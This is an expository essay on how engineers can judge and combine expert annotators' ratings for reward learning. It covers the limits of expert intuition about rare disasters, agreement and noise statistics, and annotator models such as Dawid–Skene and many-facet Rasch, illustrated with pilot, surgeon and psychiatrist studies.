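If experts often can't justify their judgments, the engineer needs another reason to trust them. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying impressive experts, and Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his showing that intuitive judgments go wrong, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next. The expert must also have had long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those cues.

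A nurse watching a sick baby and a commander watching a burning building can meet both conditions, but a stock picker cannot, however long they practice, because a stock's current price already reflects any public information that would predict its future price. Practice can even make matters worse when the feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them with the disease he had predicted.

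Shanteau's *Competence in experts* (1992) argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of task. According to Kahneman and Klein, his review found real expertise among test pilots, livestock judges, and grain inspectors, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, and clinical psychologists. Nurses, physicians, and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

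Experts can't reliably tell which of their own judgments come from skill. Kahneman and Klein note that correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same, and that confidence often depends on how coherent the available information is, even when it is flimsy. An engineer who weights each annotator's answers by stated confidence may therefore give extra weight to answers based on coherent but weak evidence.

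### Why rare disasters are different

Intuition needs feedback to become reliable. Expert annotators get quick feedback on smoothness and speed but little on rare disasters, so their confidence or agreement with each other is probably weaker evidence about rare risks than about style.

The claim about smoothness and speed is mostly right, since a pilot feels the touchdown at once and can read the airspeed throughout the approach. But experts also notice some harms quickly, such as bleeding when a surgeon cuts a vessel. The argument applies to harm that is rare or delayed, and is no reason to distrust experts about safety in general.

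The claim about disasters holds even for people with long careers. A pilot who makes 10,000 landings, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of an overrun, has about a 90% chance of retiring without one. If the danger were ten times smaller, the chance would be 99%, so most careers would look the same either way. Each smooth, long landing that ends well also reinforces the habit of landing long, a milder version of the typhoid doctor's problem. Kahneman and Klein give similar examples from other fields. They note that weather forecasters predict ordinary temperature and rain better than hail, and that loan officers struggle to pick out the few borrowers who will default.

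Even so, touchdown point, speed, and runway surface all help to predict a runway overrun, whereas a stock price has no such valid cues. The pilot lacks practice at connecting these cues to the outcome, but that gap is easier to fill because somebody else can measure them and do the calculation.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they all lack the same feedback. Ten pilots who all fly from long, dry runways may agree that floating on landing is harmless, but they are drawing on much the same experience. Agreement is more informative when the pilots learned in different places and could have made different mistakes.

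Kahneman and Klein offer some support for the experts here. The professionals Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence, perhaps because they ran personal risks, and weather forecasters and engineers typically resist giving opinions outside their competence. Pilots also run personal risks when they land, which should encourage similar modesty. But they can't admit that a situation is beyond their experience unless they notice that it is, and floating above a wet runway for ten seconds may feel much like floating above a dry one.

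The argument is not a reason to side with the more cautious expert either. If pilot B always lands firmly, B never finds out how many of the long landings would have ended well, so lack of feedback can preserve an unnecessary fear as easily as a dangerous habit.

### Learning about disasters secondhand

Experts can learn about accidents from near misses, which are far more common and can show which habits use up a safety margin. *Development of Surgical Error Reduction System (SERS) for Laparoscopic Appendectomy* describes a way to collect such evidence in surgery. Surgeons first agree on the best techniques for removing an appendix and the acceptable variations. Reviewers then watch unedited recordings and count any other departure as an error, whether or not it hurts the patient, so that they can later check which departures lead to harm. Without a system like this, people learn from a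 near miss only if they notice it and take it as a warning. A crew may not realize how far the aircraft has floated, as at Guernsey, and a pilot who stops just short of the end of the runway may conclude that there was enough room.

Simulators let people practice for emergencies they may never meet. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues describe a study in which 102 anesthesiologists worked through four simulated high-consequence incidents and answered questions about their decisions after each one. Hands-on practice also helps with rarely performed operations. In *Critical errors in infrequently performed trauma procedures after training*, 40 surgical residents operated on cadavers before and after a course, and their readiness scores rose. But trainees can learn only the regularities that designers built into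 a simulator. For example, pilots who practice in a simulator that uses the standard figure for tire grip on a wet runway would learn to expect braking that a real runway may not give them.

Accident reports give pilots what Kahneman and Klein call virtual experience. They used the term for fire commanders, who had probably imagined many more fires than they had fought, through years of thinking and talking about them. Reports also put the lesson into words, so a pilot whose worry comes from one may be better able to explain it. But reports cover the flights that went wrong, so a reader doesn't see how often crews did the same thing safely and may come to fear it too much.

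A rule can preserve the lesson of an accident after people have forgotten it. A pilot may land firmly on wet runways because an instructor insisted on it, without knowing about hydroplaning. The pilot can't give a good reason for the preference, but it may be based on other people's crashes. An inherited rule can also be left over from an older aircraft or a manager's whim. Either way, agreement among a hundred pilots who follow the rule is weaker evidence of danger than a hundred independent judgments would be.

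These replies weaken the argument but don't refute it. A pilot who has trained in realistic wet-runway overruns deserves more trust on that subject than one who has flown for thirty years without an accident. The engineer therefore needs to know how an annotator learned about the particular danger, which flying hours don't show.

### Scoring experts without an answer key

When nobody knows the right answers, researchers can still check whether an expert's judgments have some of the marks of skill. The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index divides discrimination, meaning how differently the expert rates different cases, by inconsistency, meaning how much the ratings change when the same case comes up again:

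index = discrimination / inconsistency

One common version measures discrimination as the variance of the expert's average ratings for each case, multiplied by the number of times each case appears. It measures inconsistency as the variance between repeated ratings of the same case, averaged over all cases.

In this invented example, three pilots rate the danger of three landings on the short wet runway from 0 to 10. Each landing appears twice, far enough apart that the pilots don't remember their first rating.

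| Landing | Pilot A | Pilot B | Pilot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, on the aim point | 8, 7 | 2, 3 | 2, 6 |
| Smoother, 250 m long | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 3 |
| Very smooth, 500 m long | 2, 3 | 8, 7 | 8, 6 |
| Discrimination | 12.5 | 12.5 | 6 |
| Inconsistency | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4 |
| Index | 37.5 | 37.5 | 1.5 |

For pilot B, the three averages are 2.5, 5, and 7.5. Their variance is 6.25, and doubling it gives 12.5. The variances of the repeated ratings are 0.5, 0, and 0.5, which average 0.33. Pilot C's score is low because C's ratings of different landings vary little more than C's ratings of the same landing.

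Pilots A and B get identical scores although they rank the landings in opposite orders. B judges by distance, while A treats a jolt as a sign of danger and so rates the landing that would run off the end of the runway as the safest of the three. The index can identify a pilot whose judgments are inconsistent, but it can't detect one who is consistently wrong.

An accurate pilot can also score badly for discrimination. On the long dry runway, the three landings are almost equally dangerous, so the pilot would give them nearly the same rating. The test works only if the cases differ in risk, and somebody has to establish that separately.

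Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins tested the index on aviation weather in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*. In their first study, qualified pilots, student pilots, and geography students rated the risk in a set of weather scenarios. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly, and flight experience was not related to the score. Perhaps flying hours teach pilots little about judging weather risk, as the argument about feedback would predict. Or the geography students may have followed an obvious cue, such as poor visibility, and scored well for consistency without knowing what the weather would do to an aircraft.

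### What a reward learner can infer

Suppose pilot B rejects the long landing and can say only that it "didn't look right." An engineer who treats this as a matter of taste could be discarding the kind of knowledge the neonatal nurses had. If pilot A gives a polished explanation about energy management, the engineer shouldn't assume that energy management produced the preference, or that the preference is related to safety. Annotators' stated reasons are evidence, but they need to be checked against other evidence.

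Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of the word pairs by giving them to some people and not to others and comparing the answers, rather than by asking people about it. An engineer with a simulator can test landings the same way, by keeping the touchdown fixed and doubling the length of the runway. If B's objection disappears on the longer runway, distance probably mattered to B, whether or not B can say so. The engineer should also randomize which recording appears on the right, in case annotators tend to prefer the one on the right, as the stocking shoppers did.

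The choice of reward model can help as well. *Reward Learning with Trees* fits preferences with a hierarchy of simple rules instead of a neural network. The rules sort the moments of a flight into about 20 groups, according to whether certain measurements are above or below a threshold, and each group gets its own reward. An engineer can read the tree and see which measurements predict the experts' choices without asking the experts to explain them. But if most of the long landings in the data are also smooth, the tree may attribute a preference about distance to smoothness, or the reverse, so the recordings need to vary distance and smoothness separately.

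A model fitted to an expert's judgments may be more accurate than the expert. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians used personality-test profiles to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments, and on new cases the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, apparently because the formulas were more consistent. A reward model fitted to pilot C's judgments might improve on C in the same way, but one fitted to pilot A's would reward the long landing on the wet runway every time.

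## How much experts disagree, and about what

Before fitting a reward model to the judgments of pilots like A, B and C, an engineer has to find out how much of their disagreement is inconsistency and how much is stable difference, because only the inconsistency averages out as more answers come in.

### Level, pattern and occasion

*Noise* (Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, 2021) divides unwanted variation in professional judgments into level, pattern and occasion noise. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) applies this split to doctors who grade AI systems. Level noise is the difference between a strict expert and a lenient one. Pattern noise is the difference that remains after allowing for strictness, since two equally strict experts may worry about different cases. Both are stable differences between experts. Occasion noise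 is inconsistency within one expert, who may answer the same question differently on different days. The word "noise" can mislead, because pattern noise may come from one expert knowing something the others don't.

In this invented example, three driving examiners rate the danger of three recorded drives from 0 to 10, then rate them again some weeks later.

| Drive | Examiner X | Examiner Y | Examiner Z | Average |
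|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, one second behind the car ahead | 6, 6 | 1, 1 | 6, 4 | 4 |
| Some hard braking, two seconds behind | 8, 6 | 3, 5 | 4, 4 | 5 |
| Frequent hard braking, three seconds behind | 8, 8 | 7, 7 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Examiner's average | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Examiner X is three points stricter than the other two, which is level noise. Y and Z show pattern noise, because they are equally strict but rank the drives in opposite orders, apparently because Y worries about hard braking and Z about short gaps. In three of the nine cells, the examiner's answer changed by two points between sittings, which is occasion noise.

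The variance of all 18 ratings is 4.78, and it divides as follows:

- Level: the examiners' averages of 7, 4 and 4 have a variance of 2, or 42% of the total.
- Pattern: Y's average is 4 and the smooth drive scores one point below the overall average, so strictness alone predicts that Y will give it a 3. Y gives it a 1, a miss of two points. The average squared miss over the nine cells is 1.78, or 37%.
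- Occasion: the average squared distance of each rating from the middle of its pair is 0.33, or 7%.
- Real differences between the drives: 0.67, or 14%.

(An average of two ratings still contains some occasion noise, so a careful estimate would move a little from pattern to occasion.)

With only the first rating in each cell, nobody could tell an annotator's stable view of an item from a rating that would change on another occasion. Z's 6 for the smooth drive and Y's 1 would look equally firm, although Z later changed the 6 to a 4 and Y kept the 1. Researchers can tell the two apart only if they ask some questions twice.

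Pairwise judgments remove level noise, because X is equally hard on both drives in a pair. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) gives an example from judgments of visual appeal. Annotators who gave scores had personal averages from 2.30 to 3.65, and their rankings correlated with the group's ranking at 0.71 to 0.87. For annotators who compared pairs, the correlations were 0.78 to 0.92. But X may think all three drives are unacceptable, and comparisons don't record that. If X is strict because of a low risk tolerance, the engineer loses X's view about safety along with the noise.

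### What the agreement statistics measure

Cohen's kappa compares how often two experts agree with how often they would agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raw agreement can look excellent when hazards are rare. If two examiners each flag 10 of 100 clips as unsafe, chance alone would make them agree on 82% of clips (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. In that case, both flagged 5 clips, neither flagged 85, and only one examiner flagged each of the other 10, so they disagree on two-thirds of the clips that at least one flagged. For ratings on a scale, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

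The intraclass correlation, or ICC, estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the cases. By a common convention, a value below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. In the driving table the share is 14%, and the usual correction for such a small sample takes the estimate down to zero. Averaging several experts raises reliability. If one expert's ICC is r, the average of k experts has an ICC of

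k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement within cases with the disagreement that would appear if somebody shuffled all the ratings among the cases:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than if the ratings were shuffled, and a negative value means worse than that. Alpha can be negative even when experts rank cases in the same order. Suppose one examiner rates three drives 7, 8 and 9 while another rates them 2, 3 and 4. They rank the drives identically, but alpha for evenly spaced scales is about −0.5, because the five-point gap within each case is larger than the typical gap in the shuffled data. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports on three annotators whose average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The correlations between them were weakly positive, at about 0.17,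 but alpha was 0.014 for all three and −0.109 for one of the pairs.

### Asking the same expert again

Air traffic controllers sometimes appear to disagree with themselves. Researchers recorded how controllers kept simulated aircraft apart, then replayed each controller's own solutions as advice from a computer. Controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays (23.8%), according to TU Delft's project page *MUFASA 2*. They may have been inconsistent, but they may also have distrusted the computer or disliked taking advice from anybody.

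Westin, Borst and Hilburn followed this up in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* with nine trainee controllers and five experienced ones. Each controller faced the same conflict between two aircraft four times. The aircraft approached each other at right angles, at the same speed and from the same distance, so neither was the better one to move. The researchers disguised the repeats by mirroring the scene and mixing in other scenarios (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015, *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*).

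Seven of the 14 participants always steered their chosen aircraft behind the other, four always steered it in front, and three did each twice. All five experienced controllers were consistent by this measure, though they disagreed about whether to pass in front or behind. Eight participants moved each aircraft twice, so their choice of which aircraft to move looked random. A reward model whose inputs recorded only which aircraft moved would miss the habit of passing in front or behind and treat the choices as random. Before an engineer calls an expert inconsistent, it is worth checking whether a different description of the choices would make them regular.

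The follow-up study did not establish why controllers had rejected their own solutions. Trainees accepted 78% of advice in their own style and 67% of other advice, a difference too small to be reliable with nine people. The experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, and some participants admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. Westin and colleagues conclude that individual variability or a wrong definition of each controller's style could explain the original rejections.

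Other work suggests that annotators' consistency with their own earlier judgments depends heavily on the task. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline category between harmless and cancerous, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated the same images again after six months. The weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54, and most of the changed ratings moved by one step.

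Removing a few careless annotators is unlikely to solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares how much each annotator's answers varied within a theme with how much random answers would have varied. Most annotators did better than random, and the scores formed a continuous spread with no separate cluster of bad annotators.

HealthBench, a data set for evaluating medical AI, has much more data but no repeated questions. In it, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments about whether an AI system's answer met a written criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. Differences in strictness between physicians therefore mattered very little, and dropping the votes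 of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as pattern and occasion noise, but it must also include real differences between the AI systems' answers, because their statistical model has no term for the individual case. A rough calculation gives a lower figure, about 61%. Two physicians grading the same case disagree about 22% of the time, so the variance within a case averages half of that, or 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. Separating lasting differences between physicians from passing ones would require some physicians to grade the same cases again, which Borgohain and Mariathas make their first priority for future work.

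### Information that experts lack or overlook

In HealthBench, physicians disagreed about twice as often when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. A separate group process had labeled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was that medicine has no clear answer and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Experts can apparently agree on how to respond to an open medical question if they know the facts of the case. However, these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the missing context and clarifying the wording would leave most disagreements unresolved.

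Experts can also miss information that is in front of them. In *Understanding Variance in Pilot Performance Ratings*, Mavin, Roth and Dekker (2013) had 92 airline pilots rate videos of flight crews on a standard form, and the ratings varied considerably. Roth, Mavin and Munro (2014) looked into the reasons in *Good reasons for high variability (low inter-rater reliability) in performance assessment*. Eighteen pilots from one airline worked in nine same-rank pairs, and each pair had to agree on its scores. All the pilots had practiced with the airline's assessment form and could replay the video as often as they liked.

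The video shows a simulated flight that abandons its approach in poor weather with little fuel. The captain suggests trying to land again before heading for the alternate airport, but the first officer wants to go there at once. The pairs scored the captain's knowledge anywhere from 1, the lowest possible score, to 5, the highest. Two pairs, both made up of captains, gave marks that would have required the captain in the video to repeat the assessment.

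Each pair based its scores on different facts. Only one pair noticed that the captain had asked air traffic control for a different altitude from the one the first officer requested. Another pair was the only one to notice that nobody had confirmed an altitude setting. Replaying those moments for everyone might bring the scores closer together. The dispute over fuel is safety-relevant whichever side is right, and it would probably remain because every pair had heard the captain's proposal. One pair thought the proposal compromised the fuel reserves, while another thought the captain knew exactly where the rules allowed him to save 80 kilograms.

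Roth and colleagues argue that the variation is not random, partly because a mathematical model of the pairs' reasons reproduced eight of the nine knowledge scores. This is weak evidence because the researchers themselves turned the reasons into numbers. Also, no pair scored the captain twice, so some of the variation may reflect how much a pair's own scores change from one occasion to another. *Peer Assessment of Aviation Performance* (2015), which also used 18 pilots in pairs, reports that the pairs differed in how they used evidence as well as in which facts they identified.

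### Estimates of benefit and harm

Surgeons who read the same written case may still expect different results from an operation. In one online study, a national sample of 767 surgeons read four cases with no clearly best treatment: a loss of blood supply to the bowel, bleeding in the gut, a blocked bowel and appendicitis. They estimated the chances of serious complications and of recovery, both with and without an operation, and then said whether they would operate. Depending on the case, 49% to 85% said they would. Even the narrowest range of estimates ran from 4% to 100%.

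Differences in these estimates explained 39% of the variation in decisions. For example, surgeons whose estimate of the operation's risk was one standard deviation above average were about 30 percentage points less likely to operate than those one standard deviation below.

Some of the other 61% may be inconsistency, and some may come from beliefs that a surgeon can't express as a percentage, so it shouldn't all be attributed to risk tolerance. The 39% is also uncertain as a measure of cause, because a surgeon who already wanted to operate may have chosen estimates to match. Still, the result suggests that much of what looks like boldness or caution is a difference in belief that outcome records could help correct.

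Experts can also disagree about beliefs that don't concern harm. Geurkink, Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues (2023), in *Substantial Variation in Decision Making to Perform Subacromial Decompression Surgery*, gave four cases of shoulder pain to 64 Dutch orthopedic surgeons and residents. Between 4% and 25% of them would have operated, depending on the case.

| Median estimate, range over the four cases | Would operate | Would not operate |
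|---|---|---|
| Chance that the operation reduces pain | 70–79% | 15–29% |
| Chance of complications | 3–9% | 8–13% |

Everyone thought complications were fairly unlikely, but the surgeons who would operate expected far more benefit than those who would not. Most respondents were still cautious. In two of the cases, surgeons were more likely than not to operate only when they thought benefit was more than 30 times as probable as harm.

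The surgeons' disagreement over whether to operate or use exercise therapy is safety-relevant, since an operation carries risks that exercise therapy does not. But an engineer who asked them only about danger would miss most of the reason they disagree. The surgeons who favored operating seem to have been too optimistic about its benefits. Geurkink and colleagues note that recent trials found no significant improvement in pain or function compared with placebo surgery. Few respondents chose surgery, only two in one case, and fewer than four in ten of the invited society members took part.

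### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Experts may also want different things from the same behavior. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four AI language models gave to invented messages about mental health. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on two measures of potential harm and six of quality, including empathy and how clearly the answer explained the AI system's limits. The psychiatrists first practiced with a shared rubric for 90 minutes.

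The three psychiatrists agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 for explaining limits to 0.295 for active listening, and was 0.186 for the severity of potential harm. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to 0.223–0.556. By the Spearman–Brown formula, it would take about 32 psychiatrists to raise the ICC for explaining limits to 0.75, and their average rating would be reliable but would still combine conflicting standards.

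Alpha for explaining limits was −0.203, apparently because the psychiatrists used different parts of the scale. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, while psychiatrist A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. C barely distinguished between answers, so most of the gap between C and A was in how high they scored overall, like the gap between the two examiners who ranked three drives identically. Jafari and colleagues instead take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others systematically scored it low.

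In interviews afterward, annotator C explained that an answer earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Annotator A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The rubric required a "clear role statement" for a score of 4, which is closer to C's standard than to A's. A clearer rubric might have narrowed this gap, but the two would probably still disagree about whether an AI system should give the reminder.

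In the interviews, the experts also differed more broadly in outlook. A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and passed most answers that could not. B cared most about empathy and practical next steps. C stressed that an answer suited to one cultural community might be wrong for another. B wanted warmth because, in B's view, a person who gets a cold answer may close the chat and not try again. This is a claim about harm, but an engineer could easily mistake it for a preference about style.

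The harm scores are difficult to interpret. In the rubric, a severity score of 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely, and a 5 means no foreseeable harm. C's averages of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood should therefore mean that C saw the least danger of the three psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues instead read them as a sign that C saw the most, and treat this as evidence of a unified outlook. If the psychiatrists used the scale as written, B saw the most danger, and C's strictness about limits did not go with a greater fear of harm.

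The study cannot show how common these outlooks are because it included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, and Jafari and colleagues call for replication with other panels. No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so a split over any single answer could be occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgment from one occasion to the next. C's 332 identical scores are too regular to be explained that way. In the interviews, the psychiatrists may also have given tidy explanations constructed after the fact, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. The study does establish that trained experts can apply the same written scale to the same answers and differ persistently.

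More training might not reduce disagreement. Roth and colleagues cite a study in which three years of training produced little improvement in agreement among airline evaluators. Discussion can increase agreement without improving judgment. In a survey of surgeons with 580 responses, showing respondents how their peers had answered increased the number of cases with at least 60% agreement. Some may have learned something, while others may have simply deferred to the majority. Jafari and colleagues similarly worry that agreement after longer training sessions might reflect conformity instead of independent judgment.

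### Disagreements about taste

Among ordinary annotators, much disagreement is about presentation. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two data sets in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot answers. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

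| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the system is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
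| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Safety accounts for 16% of one column and none of the other, so the balance between style and safety depends on which requests a data set contains. The researchers sometimes disagreed about the causes. When three of them labeled the same pairs independently, the kappa for their complete sets of causes was just under 0.6.

These categories describe the topic of a disagreement, which does not determine the harm. A preference for shorter answers is harmless when somebody asks whether to give a gold or silver necklace, but it could matter a great deal when somebody asks how to stop severe bleeding. Two refusals might differ only in politeness, or one might include a crisis line number. An engineer could use the categories to decide which pairs to examine first, but would still have to estimate the difference in harm. Standard reward models don't help with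 this estimate. Zhang and colleagues found that they were slightly worse than chance at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, even after training on every individual answer.

Disagreement about taste can be as stable as disagreement about danger. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers compared stories, and the average of five readers had an ICC of only about 0.27. Their answers were not random, since some cared more about a clear narrative and others about emotional immediacy. For six of the seven annotators, at least one such quality matched their overall preferences reasonably well (a kappa of 0.47 to 0.83). The psychiatrists' ICC, pooled over all eight scores, was also about 0.27, though that figure is for a single psychiatrist rather than an average of five. An engineer can see from a low ICC that experts disagree, but it looks much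 the same whether they are judging fiction or answers to suicidal people.

### Is disagreement greatest where harm is gravest?

The psychiatrists' ratings are evidence that experts disagree about grave dangers as well as minor matters, and that disagreement itself is therefore an unreliable sign of style. Jafari and colleagues measured how far the scores for each answer lay, on average, from their mean. The figure was 0.598 points for answers to messages involving suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.022). Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm.

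Disagreement was marginally higher for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, at 0.602, than for those about suicide and self-harm, which the paper's summary puts at the top. It did not rise steadily with severity, at 0.512 for mild cases, 0.497 for moderate ones and 0.552 for severe ones. The gap in disagreement between suicide and ADHD is about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. Because the measure combines all eight scores, the psychiatrists may sometimes have disagreed about the warmth of an answer to a suicidal person while agreeing about its danger.

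Psychiatrists may disagree about suicide because they rarely get quick feedback about it. In the interviews, one of the three psychiatrists said the profession is only 54% accurate at predicting suicide risk.

Data from other fields only partly fit this pattern. Across seven groups of HealthBench criteria, the rate of disagreement ranged only from 19.2% to 30.0%. It was highest for criteria about seeking more context and second highest, at 25.8%, for those about emergency referrals. In the breast biopsy research that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall but only 48% for atypia, a borderline finding rather than the most serious one. Experts seem to disagree about borderline cases whether or not the stakes are high. Stable disagreement among experts is therefore real and can be greatest where the harm is gravest, but severity is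 only one of the things that increase it.

Cleaning data by removing the items annotators disagree on most is common but risky. HelpSteer2 left pairs with high disagreement out of its original release, which is sensible if the disagreement comes from careless work or concerns layout. But removing the ten most disputed answers from the psychiatrists' data would discard seven about suicide or self-harm.

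## Modeling each annotator separately

An engineer can keep disputed items, along with the annotator ID for each judgment. An annotator model uses these IDs to fit parameters for each person, such as accuracy, strictness or personal preferences. If accuracy is the only parameter, every disagreement counts as someone's mistake.

### Error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate individual clinicians' error rates from patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Their model assumes that every item has one true answer. It also assumes that each annotator has a fixed table of error rates, which gives the probability of each response for each possible truth. Anyone who knew the truth could count the errors, and anyone who knew the error rates could work out the probable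 truth. The algorithm starts with a guess and goes back and forth:

1. Guess the probable answer to each item, for example from the share of annotators who gave each response.
2. Compare each annotator's responses with the current guesses to estimate that annotator's error rates. Estimate how common each true answer is in the same way.
3. For each item and each possible answer, multiply how common the answer is by the probability of every response the item received if that answer were true. Rescale the results so that they add up to one.
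4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In Toloka's documentation page *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, step 2 is the M-step and step 3 is the E-step. Dawid and Skene call the procedure slow but sure.

Suppose pilots D and E fly from long dry runways and pilot B from short wet ones. Each pilot reviews 1,000 recorded landings and says whether there was a hazard in each one.

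| Who disagrees with the other two | Recordings |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 847 |
| Only D | 29 |
| Only E | 29 |
| Only B | 95 |

To keep the arithmetic short, assume that half the landings are hazardous and that each pilot is equally accurate on both kinds. The algorithm then settles on an accuracy of 0.97 for D, 0.97 for E and 0.90 for B. When B alone reports a hazard, step 3 compares two products:

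- Hazard: 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.90 = 0.00081
- No hazard: 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.10 = 0.09409

The probability that B is right is 0.00081 / (0.00081 + 0.09409), or about 0.9%. If only one landing in ten were hazardous, the probability would be about 0.1%.

B's estimated accuracy of 0.90 depends entirely on B's disagreements with D and E, since the algorithm's input includes no overrun records. B could have been right all 95 times, in which case D and E would each have been wrong on 124 recordings, 95 of them together. The model rules this out because it assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, and two pilots who each err 12.4% of the time would then err together on only about 15 recordings in 1,000. But D and E learned on the same kind of runway and may make the same mistakes. Hiring more pilots like them would increase the probability the model assigns to B being wrong.

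A model can estimate each annotator's rates of missed hazards and false alarms separately. A pilot who flags every doubtful landing then gets a low miss rate and a high false-alarm rate. This describes the pilot better, but the model still counts the extra warnings as errors and discounts them.

### Strictness without error

Examiners in medicine and education often use a model that allows for strictness, the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) gives it in this form, for two neighboring marks on a scale:

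ln(P(higher mark) / P(lower mark)) = quality − severity − difficulty − step

Each case has a quality, each rater a severity and each criterion a difficulty. The last term is the height of the step between the two marks. The direction of "severe" depends on what the scale measures, so it needs checking in each study. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), the scale measures how hateful a comment is, so a rater with high severity labels fewer comments hateful.

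For a pass-or-fail verdict on a landing's safety, the last two terms are zero. If D and E have a severity of −2, B has a severity of 2, and the landing has a quality of 0, then D and E each pass it with probability 0.88, and B fails it with probability 0.88. The probability of all three verdicts together is 0.68, so this split is the most likely outcome for a borderline landing. Under Dawid and Skene's model, at least one of the three verdicts would have to be wrong.

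Differences in severity can be large. In *Application of the Multi-Facet Rasch Model*, a study of how a hospital program chose its chief residents, the severity of 55 raters ranged from −2.17 to 2.26. A candidate with an even chance of getting the higher of two neighboring marks from a rater of severity zero would have about a 90% chance with the most lenient rater and a 9% chance with the strictest. *Medical decision‐making under risk and uncertainty* reviews research in which anesthetists differed in a similar way over whether an operation should go ahead, even where guidelines were clear.

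*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) argues that raters of different severity ought to give the same comment different marks, so researchers should judge data quality by whether each rater applies the scale consistently. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* estimates how strongly each annotator's answers track the underlying trait and how high their threshold is for saying yes. An engineer could use these two estimates to tell an erratic pilot from a cautious one.

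The usual next step is to subtract severity. *A short questionnaire to assess pediatric resident's competencies* does this so that trainees' results do not depend on which judges they had. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply the same kind of model to human ratings of AI systems. Subtracting severity is fair to a trainee who had a strict judge, but with landings, the subtracted part may be B's low tolerance for risk.

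The model also cannot determine the right amount of caution. Adding 1 to every landing's quality and every pilot's severity leaves the predictions unchanged, so we can estimate from the data how much stricter B is than D, but not whether B is too strict or D too lenient.

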